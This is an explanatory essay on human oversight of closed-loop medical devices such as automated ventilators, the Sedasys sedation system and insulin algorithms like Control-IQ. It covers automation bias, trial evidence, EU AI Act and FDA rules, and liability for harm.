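In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge argued that automation can make the remaining human work harder. Designers automate the tasks they can and leave the rest to the operator, including rare emergencies. The operator also has to monitor a machine that was installed because it does the job better than a person. Bainbridge cited research showing that even motivated people cannot monitor effectively for more than about half an hour when very little happens. When something goes wrong, the operator has to handle an abnormal situation using skills they have had little chance to practice.

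She was writing about industrial plants and aircraft, but FDA has similar concerns about closed-loop medical devices. In its 2023 guidance, FDA notes that users can move from an active role to a passive one, and defines four problems that may follow. The examples in the table are invented.

| Problem | What FDA means by it | Example with a ventilator |
|---|---|---|
| Automation bias | Giving more belief to automated information without verifying it | A nurse accepts a saturation of 95% although the patient's lips look blue |
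| Complacency | Monitoring less often or less carefully because errors seem unlikely | She checks the settings every three hours instead of every hour |
| Loss of situational awareness | Knowing less about the patient or the device because the device decides and acts | She cannot say how much oxygen the patient is getting |
| Skill degradation | Losing the ability to decide and act because the device always does it | A doctor struggles to set the ventilator by hand after a sensor fails |

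The best-known experiments on the first three come from simulated flying and driving. In *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 1999), students monitored instruments with or without a computer that pointed out important events. When the computer missed an event that the instruments still showed, the students using it responded 59% of the time. Students without a computer responded to the same events 97% of the time.

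Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh tested complacency in *Performance Consequences of Automation-Induced "Complacency"* (1993). Participants flew a simulated aircraft while an automated system monitored the engines. They caught about a third of the system's failures when its reliability stayed constant, and 82% when it alternated between high and low. They did well in both cases when watching the engines was their only task, but nurses seldom have only one task.

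In *The Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problem and Level of Control in Automation*, Endsley and Kiris (1995) had people make driving decisions with an automated adviser that later failed. People who had worked under full automation understood the situation less well than those who had decided for themselves, and took longer to make decisions after the failure.

There is evidence of skill degradation in medicine. In *Endoscopist Deskilling Risk After Exposure to Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy* (2025), Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues studied four Polish centres that had introduced machine-learning software for spotting growths in the bowel. In colonoscopies done without the software, doctors found at least one precancerous growth in 28.4% of patients before its introduction and in 22.4% afterwards. The study was observational, so changes in the patients or the doctors' workload may explain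 part of the fall.

None of these experiments involved a closed-loop medical device. A nurse with a real patient also has much more at stake than a student in a simulator, so the size of the effects may differ considerably at the bedside. Complacency is also hard to distinguish from sensible behaviour, because someone with a more reliable device and five other tasks should check the device less often. Reduced checking becomes a problem when it is less frequent than the remaining risk justifies.

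*Differing Visual Behavior Between Inexperienced and Experienced Critical Care Nurses* (2021) used eye-tracking glasses to record where 28 nurses in Zurich looked while each cared for a patient on INTELLiVENT-ASV, an automated ventilation mode, for about an hour. They looked at the ventilator for a median of 13% of the time, mostly at the conventional settings and numbers and little at the panels that show what the automation is doing. Nurses with more than a year's experience of the mode looked longer at the panel for oxygen control.

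The study does not show that the nurses were complacent. It had no comparison with ordinary ventilation, and a nurse who looks at the patient may learn more than one who looks at the screen. The recordings were also made on quiet afternoons with no emergencies. But the numbers nurses looked at most are mainly the results of the ventilator's automatic adjustments, so nurses could miss a change in how much support the ventilator must give to achieve them.

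### A steady reading and a worsening patient

FDA's warning, mentioned earlier, is about that kind of change. A device can hold a measurement steady while the patient deteriorates. For example, a hypothetical patient with pneumonia on a ventilator might have an oxygen saturation of 94% at noon while breathing 40% oxygen. By six in the evening the saturation is still 94%, but the ventilator has raised the oxygen to 80%.

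Doctors judge how well the lungs are working by dividing the oxygen pressure in the blood by the fraction of oxygen in the inhaled gas. If the pressure is 72 mmHg at both times, the ratio falls from

72 ÷ 0.40 = 180 to 72 ÷ 0.80 = 90

In a patient with ARDS, a PaO2/FiO2 ratio of 100 or less counts as severe. The lungs are working half as well as they were, and the ventilator can add little more oxygen.

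With conventional ventilation, a nurse would have had to raise the delivered oxygen several times, and would probably have called a doctor long before it reached 80%. The closed loop removes that warning, but staff can replace it by setting an alarm on the treatment as well as the measurement, for example if the delivered oxygen rises by 15 percentage points within two hours. They could also record the delivered oxygen every hour, though this helps only if someone looks at the trend.

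### Whether clinicians do better than the ventilator

The third premise is that the person knows better than the device. The ACTiVE trial, reported in *Effect of Automated Closed-Loop Ventilation vs Protocolized Conventional Ventilation on Ventilator-Free Days* (2026), is the largest comparison of closed-loop ventilation with ventilation set by staff. Within an hour of starting on a ventilator, adults in seven intensive care units in the Netherlands and Switzerland were randomly assigned to INTELLiVENT-ASV, a closed-loop mode, or to conventional ventilation. The analysis included 1,201 patients.

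The researchers hoped to show that patients on the closed loop would spend more of the next 28 days alive and off the ventilator. The medians were 16.7 days with the closed loop and 16.3 without it, not a meaningful difference. According to The Bottom Line, 37.2% of the closed-loop group and 36.5% of the conventional group died within 28 days. Survivors spent 3.3 days on the ventilator with the closed loop and 2.6 with conventional care, but that difference could be due to chance.

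The closed loop produced better ventilation by the trial's own criteria, but the measure of ventilation quality came from only 13% of patients. Severe low oxygen affected 16.0% of closed-loop patients, compared with 21.1% in the other group, and fewer needed rescue treatments such as being turned onto their front. These differences were no longer statistically significant after the researchers corrected for the number of outcomes they tested.

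Staff in the conventional group followed a strict protocol and checked at least three times a day whether patients could breathe with less help. The Bottom Line notes that this is probably better than usual care in many hospitals, so the closed loop might do more good where experienced staff are scarce. Those hospitals would also have fewer people able to take over from it. The analysis excluded about a fifth of the randomised patients because researchers did not obtain written consent, but the two groups lost similar numbers.

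ACTiVE compared staff who had the closed loop, and could override it at any time, with staff who did not have it. The similar results are reassuring about staff and the closed loop working together, but they do not show how well the ventilator would do unsupervised or how many of its errors the staff caught. To find that out, researchers would have to examine each override and judge whether it left the patient better off.

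Some oversight took place before treatment began. The trial excluded patients whose oxygen sensor was likely to be unreliable, for example because of carbon monoxide poisoning, as well as people with severe obesity or certain lung and nerve diseases. Deciding that a patient is unsuitable for the closed loop may be the most useful thing a clinician does, because it requires information the ventilator lacks and can be done without time pressure.

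### Less work for nurses

Closed-loop ventilation reduces the number of times staff adjust the ventilator. *Comparison of an entirely automated ventilation mode, Intellivent-ASV, with conventional ventilation* reports a small randomised study of 24 patients with ARDS. Over 48 hours, staff made a median of 2 manual adjustments with INTELLiVENT-ASV and 17 with conventional ventilation.

Results from 220 patients on ventilators after heart surgery are similar. Nurses changed the breathing settings 0.7 times an hour with the automated mode and 1.9 times without it, and rated the automated mode 8 out of 10 and the conventional one 7. Critical alarms sounded five to six times an hour in both modes, so the automation reduced adjustments but not interruptions from these alarms. These figures cover only the first three hours, when patients are usually waking up from anaesthesia, so they may not apply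 to someone who stays on a ventilator for two weeks.

Making fewer adjustments by hand gives a busy nurse more time for the patient, but also less practice in setting a ventilator and fewer chances to notice a change. To address this, a unit could have staff set ventilators by hand in regular simulator sessions, and ask the nurse at each handover to say how much support the patient is getting and whether it is rising.

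Nurses' acceptance is weak evidence of safety. The nurses in Zurich intended to keep using the mode, with a median score of 7 on a scale from 0 to 7, but rated its safety only 3 to 3.5. They were evidently willing to rely on a ventilator they did not consider especially safe, perhaps because they expected to be there if it went wrong. Some of the research also has ties to the manufacturer. The company's head of research co-wrote *Feasibility study on full closed-loop control ventilation (IntelliVent-ASV™) in ICU patients*, which found that staff could use the mode for 95% of ventilation time.

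### Sedasys and the anaesthetist down the corridor

Sedasys, a device from Johnson & Johnson's subsidiary Ethicon, let doctors and nurses who were not anaesthetists sedate patients with propofol, a fast-acting drug that can stop a patient's breathing. It monitored oxygen, heart rate, breathing, blood pressure and responsiveness, and could reduce or stop the drug if the patient seemed too deeply sedated. Sedasys used conventional rules and was only partly closed-loop, because the clinician chose the dose.

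The FDA first rejected Sedasys, Johnson & Johnson's computer-assisted anaesthesia device, in 2010. Becker's Hospital Review's *ASA Responds to FDA's Rejection of Johnson & Johnson's Computer-Assisted Anesthesia Device* reports that the American Society of Anesthesiologists supported the rejection, partly because Sedasys could not prevent or manage a loss of consciousness. The FDA approved it in 2013 for light to moderate sedation of fairly healthy adults during examinations of the bowel or stomach. According to Johnson & Johnson's *FDA Grants Premarket Approval (PMA) For The SEDASYS® System* (2013), an anaesthesia professional had to be "immediately available", and whoever gave the sedation needed training in propofol's effects on the heart and breathing.

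The meaning of "available" was unclear. Jeffrey Apfelbaum, who chaired the anaesthetists' committee that reviewed Sedasys, told Gapinski (2016) that it could have meant in the room, a few minutes away or somewhere in the institution. If a patient stops breathing, an anaesthetist six minutes away can treat the consequences but can hardly prevent them, so the patient's safety depends on the person already in the room.

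Sedasys went on sale in October 2014, and Ethicon withdrew it in March 2016. People have explained this in several ways:

- The payment system discouraged it. Gapinski reports that Sedasys cost $150 to $200 per procedure, which the clinic had to cover from a fixed payment. An anaesthesia provider cost $600 to $2,000 but could charge a separate fee. On 1,000 procedures, insurers might save at least $600,000 while the clinic paid $150,000 or more.
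- It suited too few patients. Goudra, Singh and Chandrasekhara (2014), in *SEDASYS®, airway, oxygenation, and ventilation*, warned that these examinations often need deeper sedation than the approval allowed.
- Anaesthetists opposed it. NCSES's *Case study*, from the US government's science statistics agency, lists their opposition under the heading of "no market demand".
- Hospitals feared being sued. William Landess, a nurse anaesthetist and lawyer, suspected that the device brought more liability than most facilities wanted.
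- Johnson & Johnson was cutting jobs and restructuring its device business.

Ethicon denied that safety played a part. Sedasys had a Class I recall in 2015, but ICIJ's *Recall of Device Recall SEDASYS* attributes it to disinfectants that damaged the control unit's plastic, a problem unrelated to how the device dosed patients. A senior doctor at a Seattle hospital that had used the device in more than 8,000 procedures told Gapinski that the company had described its decision as purely economic.

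Sedasys probably failed commercially mostly because even satisfied hospitals had little financial reason to use it widely, so its failure is poor evidence that automated sedation is unsafe. The company's trial results showed fewer and milder drops in oxygen with Sedasys than with older sedatives. They don't settle whether the device was safe enough, because they included no comparison with an anaesthetist giving propofol, the form of oversight it was supposed to replace.

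### What EU law requires

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires makers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The measures must suit the risk, the system's autonomy and the setting. As appropriate, they must enable the person in charge to:

- understand what the system can and cannot do, and monitor it for faults
- stay aware of the tendency to rely on it too much
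- interpret its output correctly
- disregard, override or reverse that output
- intervene, or stop the system in a safe state

The list covers noticing, understanding and the power to act. It also requires a safe state, which matters for a ventilator because it must not simply stop. The list sets no time limit, although a stop button is useless if harm comes before anyone can press it. It also doesn't ensure that the overseer's judgement will be better than the system's. A separate article requires organisations that use high-risk AI to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority, but this duty does not apply to people using a device for themselves at home.

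None of this applies to medical devices yet. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), an amending regulation in force since 27 July 2026, moved the start of the Act's high-risk rules for AI built into regulated products, including medical devices, from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028.

Besides a delay, device makers wanted the AI requirements to apply only through existing medical device law, and Parliament proposed a change to that effect, according to Taylor Wessing's *AI-enabled medical devices and IVDs confirmed as high risk*. Lawmakers rejected it, so a device with AI generally counts as high-risk if an outside body has to assess it before sale. The Commission can limit duties that device law already imposes. In December 2025, it also proposed making device law the main framework, which would leave the AI Act a much smaller role if lawmakers agree.

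Many closed-loop devices in use today may never come under Article 14. According to the Act's preamble, its definition of AI should not cover systems that only carry out rules written by people. A blood-pressure controller with a fixed formula is probably outside the Act, but the Act does cover an insulin controller built on a neural network. Controllers that forecast with a mathematical model of the patient are harder to classify. A fixed formula can harm a patient just as badly, so makers of conventional devices would do well to meet the same requirements.

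### Who answers for harm

If the patient with pneumonia dies because nobody noticed the rising oxygen, the hospital may be tempted to blame the nurse, who was officially in charge. Madeleine Clare Elish calls this position a "moral crumple zone" in a 2019 article of that name. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver, and a human overseer can similarly take the blame for a system they barely controlled.

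It would be fairer to hold people responsible for what they could have prevented. The maker should be responsible if the ventilator had no alarm for rising oxygen, and the hospital if it switched the alarm off or gave the nurse too many patients to respond in time. The nurse should be responsible if the alarm sounded and she was free to respond but ignored it. Often more than one of them will be responsible. The device's log can help show who was, and the FDA recommends that it record how many times clinicians intervened.

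The law does not always follow this principle. The US Supreme Court decided in *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008) that patients mostly cannot sue under state law over the safety of a device that has premarket approval, the FDA's most demanding review. Sedasys had that approval. A patient injured by it might therefore have found it easier to sue the clinic than the manufacturer, which makes Landess's explanation more plausible.

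The EU is moving in the other direction with a new product liability directive, which explicitly counts software as a product and applies to products that go on sale after 9 December 2026. An injured person has to prove that a defect caused the harm, but not that the maker was negligent. If technical complexity makes the defect's role excessively difficult to prove, a court can presume it once the person has shown that it is likely.

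Someone who uses an insulin pump at home is both its overseer and the person who gets hurt if oversight fails. Users will sometimes sleep through alarms, and FDA recommends that makers plan for foreseeable misuse. A maker might argue that a user who slept through an alarm failed to supervise the pump, but if the pump is safe only when its user wakes for every alarm, the maker has relied on oversight that it had good reason to expect would sometimes fail.

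## What trials and regulatory approval establish

Trials and regulatory reviews can reveal problems that should be found before a device goes on sale, such as a pump that is safe only when its user wakes for every alarm. Neither can fully establish whether a patient can rely on the device. A trial shows how one version performed in certain people over a certain period, and an authorisation means that a regulator accepted the evidence for a stated use.

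Someone deciding whether to rely on a closed-loop device would ideally have evidence that includes:

- a random comparison with the treatment they would otherwise get
- outcomes they care about, such as fewer emergencies
- enough people to reveal rare harms
- follow-up for as long as people keep the device, often years
- participants like them in age, health and experience

Hardly any device has all of this. Control-IQ, the insulin algorithm described earlier, comes closer than most.

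### The Control-IQ trial

*Six-Month Randomized, Multicenter Trial of Closed-Loop Control in Type 1 Diabetes* (Brown, Kovatchev and colleagues, 2019) studied 168 people aged 14 to 71 at seven US university centres. Two-thirds were randomly assigned to Control-IQ, which uses a conventional algorithm, and the rest used an insulin pump and a continuous glucose monitor without automated dosing. The main outcome was time with glucose in the usual target range of 70 to 180 mg/dL.

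| | Control-IQ | Pump and sensor only |
|---|---|---|
| People | 112 | 56 |
| Time in range before the trial | 61% | 59% |
| Time in range over six months | 71% | 59% |
| Severe lows | 0 | 0 |
| Cases of ketoacidosis | 1 | 0 |

After adjustment for differences between the groups, Control-IQ users spent 11 percentage points more time in range, or

0.11 × 24 ≈ 2.6 hours a day

They also spent about 13 minutes less per day below 70 mg/dL, and their HbA1c was 0.33 percentage points lower.

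People often do better in a trial because staff are paying attention to them, but the comparison group got that attention too and its time in range did not change. Everyone completed the trial, so dropouts cannot have distorted the result, as they may have in studies of the MiniMed 670G.

However, the comparison pumps could not stop insulin in response to a predicted low, as 2 Minute Medicine points out. Some pumps could already do that without full automation, so Control-IQ's advantage over those pumps was probably smaller, at least for preventing lows. Participants also knew which treatment they had. Because everyone in the comparison group had a pump and a sensor, the trial doesn't show how much someone would gain by switching from injections.

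Time in range is also a stand-in for what patients want, which is to avoid emergencies now and damage to the eyes, kidneys and nerves later. It matters because earlier trials showed that lowering average glucose reduces that damage, but six months is too short to observe the damage itself. The ventilation trial described earlier used a more direct outcome, the number of days patients were alive and off the ventilator.

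### What zero events can mean

None of the 112 Control-IQ users had a severe low during the trial. That doesn't mean their risk was zero. If each person has a risk p over six months, the chance that n people have no events at all is (1 − p)ⁿ. The highest risk still reasonably compatible with the result is the one that would produce zero events only 5% of the time:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3 ÷ n

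With 112 people,

3 ÷ 112 ≈ 2.7%

So the trial is compatible with a risk as high as about 1 in 37 over six months, or 270 people with a severe low among 10,000 similar users. The real figure may be far lower, but this trial alone cannot show that. For ketoacidosis, which occurred once, the corresponding limit is about 4.7 ÷ n, or 4.2%.

Rarer faults are even easier to miss. Suppose a defect seriously harms one user in 1,000 every six months. A six-month trial with 112 users would have an 89% chance of recording no cases, yet among 50,000 users the defect would harm about 50 people in the same period. Researchers would need about 3,000 people with no events to bring the upper limit down to 1 in 1,000.

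The formula also holds only if future users and their devices are like those in the trial. A speaker wire that wears out after two years won't fail in a six-month trial, however many people take part. A trial published in 2019 could not have revealed the dosing defects that Tandem introduced with new software in 2025.

Combining small trials can still leave a device's risks very uncertain. *Efficacy and safety of hybrid closed-loop systems in children*, a 2026 meta-analysis of trials in children under seven, estimated that the odds of ketoacidosis were 2.16 times as high with a closed loop. The 95% confidence interval ran from 0.22 to 21.04, so the data are compatible with anything from a large reduction in the odds to a 21-fold increase.

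### What ordinary use adds

Data from ordinary use cover more people for longer than trials do, but usually lack a randomised comparison group. *One Year Real-World Use of the Control-IQ Advanced Hybrid Closed-Loop Technology* analysed data from more than 9,000 users and found that time in range rose by over 10 percentage points within two weeks and stayed there for a year, which agrees well with the trial result. The study included only people with enough sensor data before and during that year, so it provides little information about those who stopped using the system.

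Surveys can leave out even more people. *Real-World Patient-Reported Outcomes and Glycemic Results with Initiation of Control-IQ Technology* (Pinsker, Müller and colleagues, 2021) covers 1,435 of the 9,085 users its researchers invited, about 16%. Their median time in range was 79%. But about 90% of them were white, only 2.7% were on Medicaid (US public insurance for people with low incomes), and nearly three-quarters had used a Tandem pump before. Several of the researchers worked for Tandem. These results don't show that a new user with irregular meals and little support can expect 79%.

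More recent studies have similar gaps. *Open-source automated insulin delivery shows comparable glycemic outcomes*, a 2026 study of Canadian children, followed users of an open-source system and of Tandem's system for up to 18 months. It included only children who had used their system for at least six months, so it left out anyone who quit before then. *Real‐World Experience With Control‐IQ Technology in Saudi Children With Insulin‐Dependent Diabetes*, also from 2026, included 100 of 250 users at one centre. Eighty-two of the 100 had had repeated severe lows before they started, so the study does add evidence about children at high risk.

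A 2025 meta-analysis, *Daytime and nighttime glycemic control with control-IQ technology vs. standard therapy*, pooled Control-IQ trials and examined time spent in a narrower glucose range, 70 to 140 mg/dL. In the three trials that separated day from night, users' time in this range increased by 14.7 percentage points at night and 7.6 during the day. This is some evidence for trusting the system more overnight.

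### The ketoacidosis signal

The most worrying finding from larger studies is that ketoacidosis was more common with hybrid closed loops than with pumps without automation. *Hybrid closed-loop insulin therapy and risk of severe hypoglycaemia and diabetic ketoacidosis* (Karges, Rosenbauer and colleagues, 2025) used a registry of almost 14,000 people aged 2 to 20, about half on each type of device. Those on the closed loop had better glucose control and fewer comas from low glucose, though severe lows overall were about as common in both groups.

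The difference was largest in young people whose HbA1c was 8.5% or higher. Their rate of ketoacidosis was 3.43 times as high with a closed loop. DZD, a German diabetes research centre, gives the rate in the comparison group as 1.53 cases per 100 patient-years, so the closed-loop rate was

1.53 × 3.43 ≈ 5.2 per 100 patient-years

That is nearly four extra cases a year for every 100 such users. The researchers did not assign the treatments at random, so clinics may have given closed loops to people who were already struggling. But randomised trials have found a similar pattern. *Automated Insulin Delivery Systems and Glucose Management in Children and Adolescents*, a 2025 meta-analysis, found eight cases of ketoacidosis among 519 young people in six trials, and seven of the eight cases were in the groups with automated delivery.

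*Efficacy of Automated Insulin Delivery Systems in Pediatric Type 1 Diabetes*, a 2026 review, reports that trial investigators attributed the cases to failed infusion sets (the tubing and its connection to the body) or to people not using the device as instructed, so the algorithm may not be at fault. But both groups in the registry used pumps, so infusion sets alone can't easily explain why the closed-loop group had more cases. Perhaps people who trust the automation check less often and notice a blocked tube later. The registry data can't show whether this happens, but DZD's advice to monitor ketones closely makes sense either way.

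Data from another system show how hard these harms are to measure. *Real-World Clinical Impact of Using Personal Glucose Targets* covers more than 8,600 users of CamAPS FX, a hybrid closed loop with a conventional algorithm. Users reported 11 severe lows and 13 cases of ketoacidosis in over 500,000 days (about 1,370 years), or roughly 0.8 severe lows per 100 person-years. The trial of the iLet, the self-tuning pump, recorded 17.7 per 100 person-years. The systems and users differ, but a gap that large is probably due in large part to how each study collected events. Trial staff ask every participant about severe lows, while users of a commercial system may never report theirs.

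The circumstances of the CamAPS FX cases are more informative than the rate. Seven of the 11 severe lows appeared to follow manual doses that were too large, and the closed loop was not running in six of the 13 cases of ketoacidosis.

### Three routes to the US market

The FDA sorts medical devices into Class I (low risk), Class II (moderate) and Class III (high). Recalls use a separate scale, in which Class I is the most serious. A closed-loop device can reach the US market by any of three routes, and patients often call devices from all three "FDA approved".

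| Route | When a company uses it | What the company must show | Insulin example |
|---|---|---|---|
| 510(k) clearance | A similar device is already legally on sale | The new device is "substantially equivalent" to it | iLet, 2023 |
| De Novo | The device is new in kind, but of low or moderate risk | The device is safe and effective in its own right | Control-IQ, 2019 |
| Premarket approval | The device is high-risk | Clinical evidence that it is safe and effective | MiniMed 670G, 2016 |

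Clearance by similarity lets companies avoid repeating studies that would show nothing new, but small differences between devices can add up. If each new device may perform one percentage point worse than the last, the fifth successor could be five points worse than the original, even though every comparison looked acceptable. And if the evidence for the original was weak, all its successors have the same problem.

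*FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence Medical Devices in Orthopaedic Surgery* found that 22.8% of the cleared devices it examined had no reported clinical testing. But a company can run a good trial for a device that needs only clearance, as the iLet's randomised trial shows. When FDA authorises a device through De Novo, it also sets requirements, which can include clinical data, for later devices of the same type.

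A patient can learn less from a device's regulatory route than from the studies behind the decision. The route doesn't show how much a particular person will benefit, and later versions of the software may reach users under a change control plan.

### 1,357 AI devices and three patient outcomes

*1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes* (Abulibdeh, Cajas Ordóñez and colleagues, August 2026) counted the trials and publications linked to every AI-enabled device that FDA had cleared or approved by 5 December 2025.

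| Evidence found | Devices | Share of all 1,357 |
|---|---|---|
| Linked to a registered prospective trial | 34 | 2.5% |
| Trial results posted in the registry | 12 | 0.9% |
| Peer-reviewed publication | 12 | 0.9% |
| Evaluated on outcomes such as death, serious illness or readmission | 3 | 0.2% |

The figures are low even allowing for the trials that the method probably missed. The researchers found registrations through links in FDA's summary pages, could not open all of those pages, and did not systematically search for unregistered studies. They call all 34 trials prospective, but their own table lists four as retrospective. An earlier analysis, *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices*, also reported a low figure of six randomised trials among 691 AI devices, 96.7% of which had come through the 510(k) route.

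These findings are not enough to judge closed-loop treatment. The list covers AI-enabled devices of every kind, and 78% of them are in radiology, where software mostly helps people read images. Only three of the 34 trials concerned treatment. Many closed-loop devices run conventional algorithms, so they would not belong on a list of AI devices.

The review's definition of a patient-centred outcome is also strict. It excludes physiological measurements that a study does not link to clinical events, so a trial whose main outcome was time in range, such as Control-IQ's, would probably not qualify. That seems too harsh for a measure so closely tied to a person's daily treatment, but it is a fair reminder of what the trial did not measure. Abulibdeh and colleagues had no comparison group of devices without AI, so they can't say whether conventional devices do better.

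The review matters for a future closed-loop device with a learned controller. A buyer cannot assume from the device's authorisation that anyone has tested how it affects patients' outcomes, and should ask to see the trial.

### FDA's 2026 paper on generative AI

The FDA is now considering how to judge devices that use generative AI, which produces text or other open-ended output. On 18 August 2026 it published a discussion paper, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, and asked for comments by 19 October. The agency says the paper is neither guidance nor a proposed policy change.

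The paper's ideas could later affect closed-loop devices, and it raises the case of an AI agent (software that plans and carries out tasks with little supervision) whose actions control another medical device. The paper doesn't describe today's insulin pumps. According to MedTech Dive, no medical device on the market uses generative AI in a regulated way.

Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) explains that the FDA's paper rates risk on two scales. The first is what the software does, from giving information to acting by itself, and the second is how bad the consequences are if someone relies on a wrong output. Software that explains what a glucose reading means would rate low on the first scale. A generative model that set insulin doses without a person's approval would rate near the top of both.

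FDA also suggests testing such software somewhat as medicine tests doctors, because nobody can try every input it might receive. Mondaq's *A US Discussion Paper On How To Regulate Generative AI-enabled Medical Devices* (2026) describes two stages. In the first, benchmarking, the company would test the device's clinical knowledge, safety behaviour and communication outside the clinic. In the second, clinical confirmation, the company would show that the device works in real or realistic conditions. Depending on the risk, this could range from running it on old patient records, or alongside care without acting on its output, to a randomised trial.

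The analogy with doctors has limits. An exam is informative about a doctor partly because people who can answer hard questions rarely fail at easy ones, whereas software may fail at easy questions even when it can answer hard ones. A doctor also gets years of supervised practice after the exam.

The most contentious idea is that the FDA might accept more uncertainty before sale in return for closer monitoring afterwards. Monitoring thousands of users can reveal faults that no trial of practical size would find, but only after those faults have hurt people. Suppose a fault seriously harms one user in 10,000 each month. A six-month trial with 300 users would have an 84% chance of missing it. With 50,000 users, there would be about five cases a month, so if the company took four months to recognise the pattern, about 20 patients would have been injured by then. Monitoring is therefore a poor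 replacement for a trial when a device keeps someone alive, though it is a sensible addition.

FDA received more than 500 comments from patients, health care providers, companies and others, according to RAPS's *GenAI*. In *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026), the U.S. Chamber of Commerce calls the two risk scales "a meaningful conceptual advance" but wants FDA to refine them, warning that a badly calibrated framework could delay useful tools and discourage investment. The Chamber represents device makers and AI developers, who would bear the cost of stricter rules. Competency testing also has academic support. FDA cites two studies that describe generative AI as too broad and opaque for current device rules and propose regulation modelled on medical training, according to RAPS's *FDA seeks feedback on framework for regulating GenAI devices*.

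Lawyers have been more sceptical. Covington notes that the paper leaves open how much evidence each level of risk would require and how the two scales fit FDA's existing classes. Mondaq's *FDA’s Generative AI Discussion Paper Signals A Break From The Past* points out that the FDA paper leaves out the agency's earlier distinction between locked algorithms, which stay fixed after sale, and adaptive ones, which change. It also argues that the approach would almost certainly need new legislation. FDA says the paper does not address whether the agency has the legal power to do what the paper discusses.

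The head of the FDA's digital health centre has said the aim is formal guidance, according to Mondaq's *FDA Seeks Input On How To Regulate Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*. Covington estimates that formal rules could take months or years.

### How to look up a device

A patient or clinician can find much of the US evidence on a device for free. The search starts with the exact model, the software version and the sensor the device works with. FDA's public databases list clearances under numbers that begin with K, De Novo decisions under DEN and premarket approvals under P. The entry often links to a summary of the evidence. An insulin system can have several entries because FDA may have reviewed the pump, sensor and algorithm separately.

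The summary should say whether the company ran a trial, who took part and what the comparison was. ClinicalTrials.gov, the US registry, shows what researchers planned to measure, so a reader can check whether the published article reports the same main outcome. The user manual usually reports clinical results too. If the trial tested an older version of the device, the reader can ask the company what has changed.

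The FDA keeps adverse-event reports on devices already sold in a database called MAUDE. Anyone can search it online by brand name, manufacturer and date, although Abulibdeh and colleagues describe it as non-public. Companies must report deaths, serious injuries and certain malfunctions that they learn about. Patients and clinicians can report voluntarily.

These reports are best for learning how a device fails. Ten accounts of pumps that stopped after their owners charged them overnight are a good reason to charge during the day, even if nobody knows how common the problem is. But like the injury counts in recall notices, the reports don't give a rate or prove what caused an injury. The company and a hospital may also both report the same event, and a report may not mention the software version.

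Trends in report counts can also mislead. Suppose a pump has 400 reports in one year and 800 the next, while the number of users grows from 50,000 to 120,000. Reports have doubled, but the rate has fallen from 8 to about 6.7 per 1,000 users. A new model with no reports may just have very few users.

Anyone whose device malfunctions can make the database slightly more useful by reporting the malfunction to the FDA as well as to the maker. The report should give the time, the software version, what the display showed and any independent measurement, such as a finger-prick result. Keeping the failed part also helps, because the maker may be able to examine it.
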